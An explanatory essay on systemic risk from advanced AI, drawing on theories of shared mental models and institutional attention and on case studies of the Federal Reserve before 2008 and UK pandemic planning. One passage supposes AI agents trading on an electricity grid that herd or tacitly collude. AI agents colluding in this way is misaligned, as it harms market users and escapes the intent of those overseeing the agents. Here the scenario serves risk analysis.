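# Global systemic risk from advanced AI: how institutions notice it, and what past emergencies show

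## Systemic risk, mental models and institutional attention

Systemic risk is the risk that failure spreads through the links between the parts of a system until the whole system stops working. The term comes from finance, where it means the risk that an entire banking system or market collapses, as opposed to one bank failing with losses the others can absorb. Researchers and officials now also use it for public health, electricity supply and government, and increasingly for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because many of these systems have begun to rely on AI at the same time. European Union law on AI gives the term a narrower meaning.

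Central banks and financial stability authorities are responsible for watching for such failures across the financial system, as health agencies are for epidemics and intelligence services are for attacks. Staff at these institutions never have time to look at everything, and they interpret what they do look at through assumptions they share with their colleagues. Whether an institution sees a danger from AI coming therefore depends partly on how the technology could make a whole system fail, and partly on how the institution directs its staff's attention.

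### How whole systems fail

Failure can spread from one part of a system to the next, which economists call contagion. A bank that fails cannot repay the banks that lent to it, some of those lenders then fail too, and depositors elsewhere withdraw their money in case their own bank is next. In network models of banking, adding links between banks at first makes the system safer, because many lenders each absorb a small part of any loss. Once the links pass a certain density, they spread losses further.

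In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing, even if none of them harms another. For example, if ten hospitals share one power line and it fails, they all lose power at once.

Endogenous risk is risk that participants create by their own reactions. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin proposed the term in 2002. Suppose every bank has a rule to sell shares once its measure of risk passes a limit, and the measure rises when prices swing. A modest fall in prices pushes some banks over the limit. They sell, prices fall again, and more banks cross the limit, although each has acted prudently by its own rule. In calm times, measured risk falls while a bubble inflates, and this encourages more borrowing even as the actual danger grows.

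A small calculation shows why a common cause matters so much and why it is hard to see. Take ten banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is to say never. Now let a tenth of each bank's risk come from one supplier that all ten use, say a firm that runs their payment software. The supplier has a 0.1% chance of a breakdown that ruins all ten banks, and each bank keeps a risk of about 0.9% of its own. Then

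P(all ten fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. The chance of total collapse has grown by a factor of 10¹⁷. Yet each bank is exactly as safe as before, and the expected number of failures is still 0.1 a year.

An inspector who examined the banks one at a time would find a 1% risk of failure at each and see no reason for alarm. The historical record would hardly help, because both versions of the system produce three failures on average over thirty years, and there is a 97% chance that the shared supplier has never broken down in that time. Years with at least one failure are even slightly rarer with the shared supplier (8.7% against 9.6%), because some failures happen together. These figures are invented, and a real supplier's breakdown would seldom ruin every customer, since banks hold reserves and can sometimes switch suppliers. But the danger lies in what the banks have in common,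 which an inspector would not find in the file on a single bank.

### Harm from AI without a malfunction

Early discussion of AI risk mostly sorted harms into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically, often with malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where an engineer was careless or someone meant harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions.

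Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. AI that processed sensor data well enough to track submarines and missiles could undermine that confidence and press even a defensively minded state to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system were used in the war that followed.

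Structural pressures also shape the risks from AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A useful test of whether a risk is structural is to ask whether it would fall much if a single person behaved differently.

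The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. In the discussion under another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took "structural" to mean that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By that definition, the Uber crash hardly qualifies, since identifiable people disabled a brake. It seems better to ask how much accident, misuse and structure each contributed to an event than to assign the event to just one of them.

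More recent authors discuss the structural idea as systemic risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "systemic" for harms, such as concentrated power or cascading infrastructure failures, that no single actor intends and that can occur without any individual AI system behaving badly. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study the narrower problem of how many AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, interact with one another. In one of their two scenarios, agents trading power on an electricity grid may herd and make prices volatile, or may tacitly collude. In the other, interacting agents in a welfare system may end up scoring citizens although nobody set out to build a scoring scheme. Because these are scenarios rather than experiments, they show how such harm could arise but not how often it would.

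Herding is endogenous risk with software in place of traders. Suppose the ten banks in the earlier example all take advice from the same frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Advice to sell an asset may be right for any one bank, but if all ten receive it in the same minute and act on it, their selling causes the fall in price that they hoped to avoid. An evaluator who tested the model by itself would find nothing wrong with it.

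### Shared mental models

A systemic risk has no broken part and often no culprit, so it differs from the dangers inspectors have learned to look for. What people look for depends on their mental models, which are simplified pictures of how some part of the world works. People use these models to interpret events and predict what comes next.

Mantzavinos, North and Shariq (2004), in *Learning, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, describe a mental model as the final prediction the mind makes before it gets feedback. If events contradict the prediction, the person may revise or abandon the model. If events confirm it many times, it becomes a belief, and a system of such beliefs filters new information. People who talk to one another while solving the same problems come to share mental models, which let them interpret the same evidence in the same way. This is useful but also hazardous.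 The World Bank observed in 2015 that without shared mental models, people could often not build institutions or solve collective problems.

A decade earlier, the economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North (1994) had connected mental models to institutions in *Shared Mental Models*. They argued that the rules governing an economy grow out of the mental models of the people in it, that past learning constrains later ideas, and that poor performance can persist for a long time as a result. Their reason is that feedback often fails to settle disputes. A shopper soon finds out whether a purchase was good, but Denzau and North write in a later version of the essay that under real uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, people with different experience hold different theories, and what happens to them is not enough to make the theories converge. They cite the economist Frank Hahn, who noted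 that people can act on any of a range of theories without ever meeting an event that changes their minds.

Systemic failures are hard to learn about from experience because they are rare. By one estimate, a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis about once in 43 years, so many officials will spend a career without the experience that would correct their mental models.

North and his co-authors use "institution" for the rules of the game in a society and call the players organisations. In ordinary usage a central bank is an institution too, and the idea of shared mental models also applies to organisations of this kind. An agency's mandate, forecasting tools, training and routines can keep a shared mental model in place after the people who first held it have retired. A model that has become part of an agency in this way is called an institutional paradigm.

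If the theory is right, professions with different training should read the same evidence differently. Their readings should converge quickly where feedback is fast and clear, and slowly or never where it is slow or unclear. If rival professions converged without any new feedback, that would be evidence against the theory.

### Attention inside an organisation

Two officials with the same mental model may still notice different things because they sit on different committees. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built a theory of company behaviour on this point, drawing on Herbert Simon's work from half a century earlier. In this theory, people act on what they attend to, which depends on the situation they are in, and the organisation largely determines who is in which situation.

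Organisations direct their members' attention through what Ocasio calls channels, which are specific meetings, reports and procedures, each with a place, a duration and an agenda. A committee that meets in a factory will tend to think about production. Rules, job descriptions and resources then give some issues more standing than others. Attention in this theory covers "answers" as well as "issues". Answers are the plans and procedures that staff already have available, and those that fit existing resources have an advantage. A threat that the organisation has no tools to address will therefore be at a disadvantage in getting staff time, however serious it is.

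Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues as evidence that situations steer attention. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where a single piece of litter lay on the ground, apparently because seeing it reminded them of the rule against littering.

An institution's attention is what it spends its limited time, staff and meetings on. Outsiders can count traces of it, such as mentions in documents, agenda time and budgets. The theory's most testable claim is that small differences in channels should change what people notice and then what they do. If two agencies receive the same warning and only one has a standing agenda item for it, that agency should act sooner. Moving the item elsewhere should change behaviour even if the staff stay the same.

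One study relevant to the theory examined American banks from 2002 to 2010, a period that includes the mortgage crisis. According to the summary by Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, banks whose top managers kept their attention both focused and consistent were more likely to form plans to reduce their exposure to property loans. This is encouraging, but the study concerns the quality of managers' attention, not a change of channel, and well-run banks might both sustain attention and plan to reduce exposure without one causing the other. The wider literature is hard to synthesise. Brielmaier and Friesl reviewed 173 articles on Ocasio's theory and called the research "complex and incoherent".

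### Long neglect and sudden shifts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study attention in governments, as Ocasio does in firms, and find that policies barely change for years and then change abruptly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain both phases by the limited attention of top leaders. Communities of specialists handle thousands of issues in parallel, out of public view. Where one interest dominates such a community, it has a policy monopoly, which rests on a simple, favourable image of the policy and counteracts pressure for change. A president and a legislature, by contrast, can take up only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers bring other views of it, and the attention it receives attracts more.

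Whether this happens often depends on framing, which means describing a problem so that some causes and remedies stand out and others drop from view. As long as Americans associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, specialists alone controlled the policy. Their control began to collapse when opponents portrayed nuclear power as dangerous and harmful to the environment. A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves an issue up the official agenda, can start the process, but so can an accumulation of minor events. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together in the United States. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

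From this account Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, derive a prediction about numbers. An ideally careful official would combine many indicators into an index,

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ,

where each I is the reading of one indicator and each w its weight, according to how relevant and reliable it is. The official would then adjust policy in proportion to L. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent readings with similar weights follows roughly a bell curve, even if the separate readings do not. Real officials, on this account, lock on to one indicator. Errors from the neglected ones build up until nobody can ignore them, and then policy overcorrects. Information about abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, for example, was plentiful before photographs of it appeared, but policymakers had treated the matter as irrelevant.

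In a simulation, Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 values for each of five irregularly distributed variables and took weighted sums of them. With equal weights, the kurtosis of the sum, a measure of how much of the distribution lies in extreme values, was 2.94, close to the bell curve's 3. With a weight of 0.8 on one variable and 0.05 on each of the others, it was 5.65. Yearly changes in sixty categories of the American federal budget from 1947 to 2003 are distributed like the second sum, with a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more huge ones than in a bell curve.

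The theory has passed a real test, because the budget data could have come out bell-shaped, which would have counted against it. Baumgartner and colleagues also accept that they would have to question it if the jumps appeared only at some levels of the budget or only in some periods. The inference from the shape of the data to its cause is weaker. Pooling sixty categories, some steady and some volatile, can produce heavy tails even if each category follows a bell curve. The argument from the central limit theorem also assumes that the signals reaching officials are largely independent, and the ten banks show how a common cause can make many indicators go bad at once. Some of the jumps may therefore be proportionate responses to abrupt changes in the world. The pattern is also too general to explain why one agency missed a threat that another caught. Yildirim (2022), in *Stability and change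 in the public's policy agenda*, describes earlier research as finding policy agendas "invariably punctuated".

### Paradigms and explanation after the fact

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists normally work on puzzles within a framework set by a few admired achievements. They put down results that do not fit, which he called anomalies, to error or leave them for later. If anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the framework and a rival may replace it. If Kuhn was right, we would expect scientists to blame the instrument before the theory, and to keep a framework until they have another to go to. We would also expect the people who devise the new one to be mostly young or new to the field.

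Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one senses of it in the book, and Kuhn later split the idea into narrower ones. The looseness is a bigger problem in the study of government agencies, because "paradigm" can then explain any outcome after the fact. A researcher can say that staff ignored a warning because their paradigm filtered it out, or that they heeded it because their paradigm had shifted. Ocasio's theory has a milder form of this problem. He counts it as an advantage that his model accounts for both stability and change, but admits that its mechanisms are very general. He avoided the word "paradigm" because it suggests that an organisation's working rules fit together, when in practice they are often fragmented and partly contradictory.

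The objection is much weaker if the evidence for an assumption predates the failure it is supposed to explain. A planning manual or forecasting model can show what staff expected, and which readings they would have discounted, before anyone knew the outcome. The case is stronger still if another group with different training reached a different conclusion from the same information. Even then, other explanations are possible. Perhaps nobody had the crucial information, or people had it but lacked the authority or incentive to act. They may also have judged sensibly and been unlucky. For example, in the system with the shared supplier, an official who forecast every year that the ten banks would not all fail would be right 999 times in 1,000.

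## The Federal Reserve before the 2008 financial crisis

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. Its main policymaking body, the Federal Open Market Committee, brings together the Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks eight times a year to set interest rates. The Fed publishes a transcript of each meeting about five years later, so outsiders can check what officials assumed before a failure.

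The Fed was well placed to notice trouble before the 2008 crisis. It employed about 500 economists and 2,500 supervisory staff, according to *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), and one of its official duties was to contain systemic risk. Even so, its policy committee had spent little time on the markets that brought the American financial system close to collapse. Researchers who have studied the committee's transcripts disagree about why.

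### From unpaid mortgages to a banking panic

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit. In the early 2000s American lenders made many of them, often with a low "teaser" rate that later rose, and sometimes to borrowers who had no income, job or assets. Lenders seldom kept these loans. Banks pooled thousands of them and sold investors claims on the repayments, a practice called securitisation.

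The banks cut each pool into slices that took losses in a fixed order. The bottom slice typically absorbed losses up to 3% of the pool, and the middle slice absorbed the next 15–20%. The top slice, about 80% of the pool, lost money only after that, so rating agencies usually gave it their highest grade, AAA. Banks then combined the riskier slices of many pools into new pools and sliced those to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), whose top slices often received high ratings too.

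Banks could make a safe security out of risky ones only if the risks had no strong common cause, like the supplier that the ten banks shared in the earlier example. Suppose a CDO contains ten risky slices, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its top slice loses money only if at least five of them do. If the ten are independent, the top slice has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of losing money. If they fail only together, in a nationwide fall in house prices, the chance is 1 in 20. The high ratings depended on the assumption that defaults would remain weakly related.

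Investors could also insure against default by buying credit default swaps. By 2007 these contracts covered a nominal sum of nearly $60 trillion. The insurer AIG had sold so many that its failure would have hurt everyone who relied on its promises.

Finally, banks held many of these assets with borrowed money, or leverage. A bank that owns $100 of securities and borrowed $96 to buy them has a stake of $4. If the securities fall in price by 1%, that stake shrinks to $3. To return to its original ratio of $25 of assets for each dollar of its own, the bank has to sell $24 of securities, which lowers their price for every other bank. Once lenders could no longer tell which banks would survive such losses, they stopped lending to banks.

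To foresee the crisis, an official therefore had to connect house prices to foreclosures, foreclosures to securities, and securities to the banks and insurers that had bought them with borrowed money or guaranteed them.

### What the committee heard in 2005 and 2006

The press was already worrying about a housing bubble when the Federal Open Market Committee met in June 2005, and the meeting opened with five staff presentations on the subject. In the first, "Is Housing Overvalued?" (slides in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2005), the economist Joshua Gallin compared house prices with rents and warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought solid fundamentals could explain the prices. Another economist, Andreas Lehnert, argued that rising prices had increased homeowners' equity and so supported the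 quality of mortgage lending. His reasoning was partly circular because it depended on prices staying high, which was the question before the committee.

Several members came close to describing the mechanism of the later crisis. Governor Susan Bies said that adjustable-rate loans had gone from 16% to 50% of new mortgages in a year. She added that private firms were securitising unconventional loans, and asked where market discipline would come from if lenders could pass on the risk. Governor Mark Olson wondered whether investors in mortgage securities would be the last to recognise the danger. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said his supervision staff saw "an accident waiting to happen". Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011) gives a longer quotation, in which he added that it was probably not a systemic national risk.

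By the end of the second day the mood was calm. Two regional presidents called the presentations comforting or reassuring, and Bies herself said she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital. The committee also ruled out using monetary policy to deflate a bubble if there was one, according to the minutes, which the Los Angeles Times covered that July in *Fed Won't Target Housing Market*.

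The committee returned to housing at length in December 2006, by which time Ben Bernanke had succeeded Alan Greenspan as chairman. Bies warned that many securitised mortgages carried much more risk than investors had realised. Other members described a two-track economy in which housing and car-making could languish while the rest did well. Bernanke observed that the weak part was about 15% of the economy. That figure helps in estimating how much a halt in building would reduce output, but not in working out which banks would fail if borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. Bank failures depend on who holds the mortgages and how much those holders have borrowed.

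### How much attention the danger received

These two discussions show that members knew about many parts of the crisis. To measure how much attention members paid to them, Golub and colleagues counted keywords in the transcripts of every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words about inflation usually came up hundreds of times per meeting, and words about growth nearly as often. Members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages, CDOs or credit default swaps until 2007, when markets were already in distress.

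The Fed's other output was similar. Its staff produced between 1,200 and 1,500 articles, speeches and other documents a year. From 2002 to 2004, only two to four a year touched on securitisation, mortgage-backed securities or subprime lending. In 2005 and 2006, about five to seven did. In 2007, the number on subprime lending alone passed forty.

A committee that meets to set interest rates can be expected to talk mostly about inflation and growth, so the gap between the counts is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The researchers also chose their keywords knowing that the crisis had happened, and hindsight may have biased their choice. The counts better support the narrower claim that concern about these markets did not grow between 2003 and 2006, although the markets were growing very fast. Worldwide sales of CDOs roughly doubled in 2004 and nearly doubled again in each of the next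 two years.

The most telling count concerns the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an event whose importance was clear at the time. LTCM was a hedge fund set up in 1994 by a group that included Nobel Prize-winning finance theorists and a former Fed governor. It borrowed heavily to bet that small differences between asset prices would close. In 1998 a debt crisis in Russia widened those differences, and the Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue the fund.

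At the committee's meeting that September, staff reported that LTCM had financed $125 billion of assets with short-term loans and held derivatives with a nominal value of $1.45 trillion. One official put the fund's off-balance-sheet leverage at 100 or 200 to 1 but said he did not know how to calculate it. More than fifteen institutions had very large positions with the fund, and nobody had noticed how large the total had become. Governor Laurence Meyer called the episode important to study and complained that reporters had known more about LTCM than he did.

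After one further conference call, Fed policymakers mentioned the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) only twice at meetings between 1999 and 2006, both times in passing. Of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008, 12 mentioned it. LTCM had combined heavy leverage, opaque contracts and models that extrapolated from recent history, as the mortgage market would a few years later.

### Cleaning up afterwards

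Fed officials had openly stated the reason for their calm before the crisis. Bernanke and the economist Mark Gertler had argued in academic papers that central banks should aim for stable inflation rather than try to correct asset prices. On this view, bubbles are hard to identify in time, and raising interest rates enough to burst one may do more harm than the bubble. If the bubble bursts by itself, the central bank can cut rates to limit the damage. In 2004 Greenspan judged that this strategy had worked after technology shares collapsed a few years earlier. Golub and colleagues treat the doctrine as the core of the Fed's paradigm and call it "post hoc interventionism" in the abstract of their published article.

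The doctrine came with a belief that lenders would protect themselves. At a congressional hearing in 2008, Greenspan said that loan officers had known far more about their borrowers than the Fed's best regulators could. He also conceded that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders.

The Fed before 2008 is a clear case of repeated confirmation strengthening a mental model. In Equitable Growth's *Tuesday Focus* (2014), the economist Brad DeLong listed shocks that Greenspan's Fed had managed, including the stock market crash of 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, LTCM and the technology bust of 2001. DeLong admitted that this record had made him confident too. If officials saw LTCM as a crisis-management success, as DeLong did, they had little reason to keep studying it as a warning.

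The experience of 2001, which seemed to confirm the Fed's approach, did not test whether the Fed could clean up after a mortgage bust. When technology shares collapsed, the losses fell mostly on people who had bought them with their own money. The mortgage boom involved leverage and securitisation, so losses could bring down the institutions through which a cut in interest rates normally reaches borrowers.

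### Topic modelling and the separate conversations

In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz attribute the problem to macroeconomic theory, the study of the economy through totals such as output, employment and inflation. Most of the committee's members had learned to interpret events through this theory. The sociologists argue that it gave members no way to connect foreclosures, mortgage securities and the wider economy.

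Their working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tests this with topic modelling, a statistical method for finding out what a large body of text is about. A keyword count requires the researcher to know in advance which words matter. A topic model instead groups words that tend to occur in the same passages. In the standard version, the researcher divides the transcripts into short documents, such as individual remarks, ignores the order of the words in each, and chooses how many topics to look for. The model treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word, and treats a remark as a mixture of topics. The probability of finding a given word in a remark is then

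P(word) = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₖpₖ,

where each s is one topic's share of the remark and each p is the word's probability within that topic. For example, if "prices" makes up 5% of the words in an inflation topic and 4% in a housing topic, a remark that is 70% inflation and 30% housing should contain it at a rate of 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 4% = 4.7%. A computer adjusts the shares and probabilities until they fit the actual text as well as possible. The researcher reads the commonest words in each topic, gives the topic a name, and tracks its share from meeting to meeting. Those shares serve as a measure of attention.

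The working paper reports that macroeconomics dominated throughout the meetings from 2000 to 2008. Members discussed each element of the crisis separately but never connected them. The paper's close reading of the transcripts led to the same conclusion. It found little recognition of a serious economic meltdown, even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The article adds that members generally interpreted discomforting facts favourably and treated anomalies as marginal or normal.

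The close reading matters because the statistics alone could mislead. The model divides the text more finely when a researcher asks for more topics, so it may put housing and securities in separate topics even if some members linked them. A model that ignores word order also cannot distinguish a member who says that falling house prices will ruin the banks from one who says they will not.

Transcripts are also an imperfect record of what people think. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) applied topic modelling to the same committee's deliberations before and after 1993, when they became more open to the public. They found that openness made members more disciplined but also more inclined to conform, and that the gain in discipline appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity. Some members may therefore have kept worries out of the record.

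### Theory or routine?

Golub and colleagues doubt that abstract theory explains so much. Members seldom cited academic papers, and from 1996 to 2007 nobody at a meeting mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all available information. The discussions were pragmatic and full of anecdotes from local businesses. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, the three researchers list overuse of academic models among the explanations with limited validity. But the missing citations are weak evidence, because people who share an assumption don't need to name it, and almost two-thirds of the Fed's top officials in those years had doctorates in economics.

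They put more weight on routines. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so they seldom replied to a worry that one of them raised. When Bies asked about the new markets for mortgage securities in September 2005, Greenspan suggested a coffee break. Members also wanted to present a united front, and could spend a long time on the wording of the public statement. Between 1996 and 2007, the Fed's supervisors, who examined banks and knew most about their risks, attended only the LTCM meeting, the June 2005 meeting and the last two meetings of 2007. Members mentioned the supervision division only eight times in those years.

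Theory could still influence the committee through the staff's forecasts, as the full paper by Golub and colleagues acknowledges. Before each meeting the staff circulated a forecast known as the Greenbook, which Meyer jokingly called the committee's thirteenth member. About 60% of members' references to it from 2005 to 2007 were supportive. The summary and forecast in the January 2006 edition ran to 51 pages, 3 of them on finance. The forecasts came from a model of the economy in which house prices mattered mainly because people spend more when they feel richer. In September 2007, with the crisis under way, the Fed's research director told the committee that much of what had happened in financial markets did not feed directly into the staff's models. So even a member as pragmatic as Golub and colleagues describe could receive a view of the economy that left banks out.

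DeLong objected to the sociologists' thesis on different grounds. He named four members who thought like macroeconomists, Janet Yellen, Donald Kohn, Frederic Mishkin and Eric Rosengren, and said they understood the situation in 2008 better than most of their colleagues. If macroeconomics had kept the Fed from recognizing the danger, these four should have been among the last to recognize it. But his evidence dates from after the panic had begun. In June 2005 Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, had suggested that financial innovation made housing a more attractive asset. Training in macroeconomics may help officials respond to a banking crisis without helping them anticipate one. DeLong also had in mind an older tradition that deals with panics and credit, both of which the Fed's forecasting model largely left out.

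Macroeconomists' worries at the time provide better support for the sociologists. INET's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* recounts that many prominent macroeconomists did forecast a crisis in the years before 2008. They expected China and other Asian countries to stop buying American debt or sell what they held, which would sink the dollar. They focused on this danger because their framework tracked net flows of money between countries, and America had a huge deficit with Asia. If European banks borrow $500 billion in New York and use it all to buy American mortgage securities, the net flow is zero, so the framework shows no problem. But those banks can now fail if the securities lose value or the lenders want their money back. In 2008 the dollar rose, and the run was on banks on both sides of the Atlantic.

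To separate the effects of theory and routine, a researcher would need cases in which only one of them varied. The June 2005 meeting is a rough example. It had staff presentations on housing, an extended discussion and supervisors in the room, so several of the usual obstacles were missing, but members still came away reassured. That counts against routine as the whole explanation, though one meeting is a poor substitute for a standing agenda item. On the other hand, Greenspan warned in a May 2005 speech that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could inflict losses on the firms it traded with. If members regularly made such connections in speeches but not at meetings, the format of the meetings would be the more likely explanation.

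The supervisors' files from those years would be even more informative. If examiners without training in macroeconomics had linked mortgages to the solvency of banks, but their reports had not reached the committee, both explanations would be stronger. If the examiners had been as unconcerned as the committee, it would be hard to blame either macroeconomic theory or who attended the committee's meetings. Guynn's remark about his staff suggests that some of them were uneasy, but also that he did not think the danger was national.

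Golub and colleagues also considered whether banks had captured their regulator. They found no sign of corruption, though public transcripts would be unlikely to contain any. A simpler explanation is that the Fed lacked information about firms it did not supervise. In January 2008 William Dudley, a senior New York Fed official who had come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, told the committee that the condition of the specialist bond insurers was still unclear. This lack of information explains some of the Fed's slowness once the crisis began, but it explains less about the earlier years, when the committee showed little urgency about getting that information.

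### Warnings from Jackson Hole

Some economists had warned the Fed at the conference that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City holds each August for central bankers and academics in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In 2003 Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued there that dangerous financial imbalances could build up even while inflation stayed low. Two years later Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told the conference that pay schemes and new financial products encouraged managers to copy one another and take short-term profits at the risk of a catastrophe.

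The Fed's leaders almost certainly knew about these papers, but they already had a strategy for bubbles, which was to mop up after they burst. The 2005 conference was about the lessons of the Greenspan era, and another paper there, by the economists Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis, identified this strategy as Greenspan's legacy. Anyone who accepted it could agree with Rajan that a crash was possible and still see no need to act beforehand. Rajan's warning was also about bankers' incentives, while the committee's main tool was a single interest rate. The members had some discretion over bank regulation and considered using it in June 2005, but they largely dismissed the idea as undesirable or unnecessary.

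Research inside the Fed also had little effect. In 2004, three years before the market collapsed, Fed economist Michael Gibson pointed out in a published paper that CDOs were vulnerable to simultaneous defaults and economic downturns. This vulnerability was the weak point in their ratings.

The two outside warnings fit different explanations of the Fed's failure. Borio and White were economists concerned with monetary policy, like many at the Fed, but they worked for an organisation that set no country's interest rate. This suggests that the job mattered more than training. Rajan specialised in banking and finance, and his case suggests that training mattered more. His colleagues at the IMF mostly missed the crisis, and the IMF's own evaluators later attributed this partly to reliance on similar models and partly to isolated departments. Two examples cannot show which explanation is right,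 especially as scholars remember these papers because they turned out to be correct. The economists who forecast a run on the dollar were also eminent, and an official in 2005 could not have known for certain which warnings to believe.

### What changed the Fed's attention

The committee's attention shifted in the summer of 2007, when the gap between the interest rate banks charged one another for dollars and the rate on US Treasury bills reached two percentage points, a sign that banks no longer trusted each other to survive. Mentions of CDOs and credit default swaps at the committee's meetings rose sharply that year, then fell in 2008 as members turned from diagnosing the crisis to containing it. In March 2008 Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, said it was good to see bank supervisors at the table and suggested inviting them more often.

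After the near-collapse, Congress widened the Fed's powers over large financial firms in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Economists began to study how the balance sheets of large banks expand and contract together, and regulators wrote special rules for about thirty of the world's largest banks. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks across borders, and it now also monitors AI. Golub and colleagues cautioned that the American reforms might fail unless the Fed also reorganised its committee's meetings and brought its researchers, supervisors and policymakers closer together.

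## Health authorities and COVID-19: influenza plans and the dispute over airborne spread

Before 2008 the Federal Reserve's policy committee had spent little time on the markets that failed. British emergency planners, by contrast, had ranked a pandemic as the country's most serious civil emergency risk since 2005. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, placed the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness. The government had paid attention to the danger of a pandemic but misjudged what one would be like, and when COVID-19 arrived a few months later, it abandoned its only pandemic strategy almost at once.

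Two assumptions, both held for reasons, mattered in the COVID-19 pandemic, which some planners now use as a model for an AI emergency. UK officials expected an influenza pandemic and assumed nobody could stop it spreading. Infection-control specialists at the World Health Organization (WHO) and elsewhere expected respiratory viruses to travel mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground.

### Planning for influenza

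The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, is a public investigation that can compel evidence. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Much of the evidence comes from the government's classified risk assessment, whose public version, the National Risk Register, now also covers AI.

Officials built this assessment from "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each a challenging but plausible scenario that represented a group of similar risks. They had two for infectious disease in humans. In the 2019 edition, one was an influenza pandemic that made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000, and the other was a new disease other than influenza that made 2,000 ill and killed 200. Officials assumed that the influenza scenario would represent every kind of pandemic, so they did not write one for a new coronavirus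 that spread as widely as influenza.

The scenarios also differed in their assumptions about the response. Officials assumed that contact tracers would contain the new disease, but for influenza they left out the effect of countermeasures because it was hard to predict. A planner who read both scenarios could easily conclude that tracing was for small outbreaks and that a large one had to run its course.

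These figures were less certain than they looked. The small scenario was based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, which had only one confirmed case in the UK. In 2013 expert advisers said another event on that scale was likely, but warned that they could give no estimate for anything larger. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. That implies a chance of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, over ten years. But a rate based on influenza pandemics cannot be used to estimate the chance of other kinds of pandemic.

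The health department's 2011 strategy applied the same thinking. Its planners allowed for half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those people dying. For the 67 million people in the UK in 2020, that comes to

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The planners thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or when it arrived, and they aimed to "cope with" as many as 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible.

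Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that this doctrine was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a policy he had inherited and then left in place for a year and a half, but he was probably right. A plan for a coronavirus would still have left the country without mass testing if officials had not expected to stop the virus. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed with him. Whitty believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

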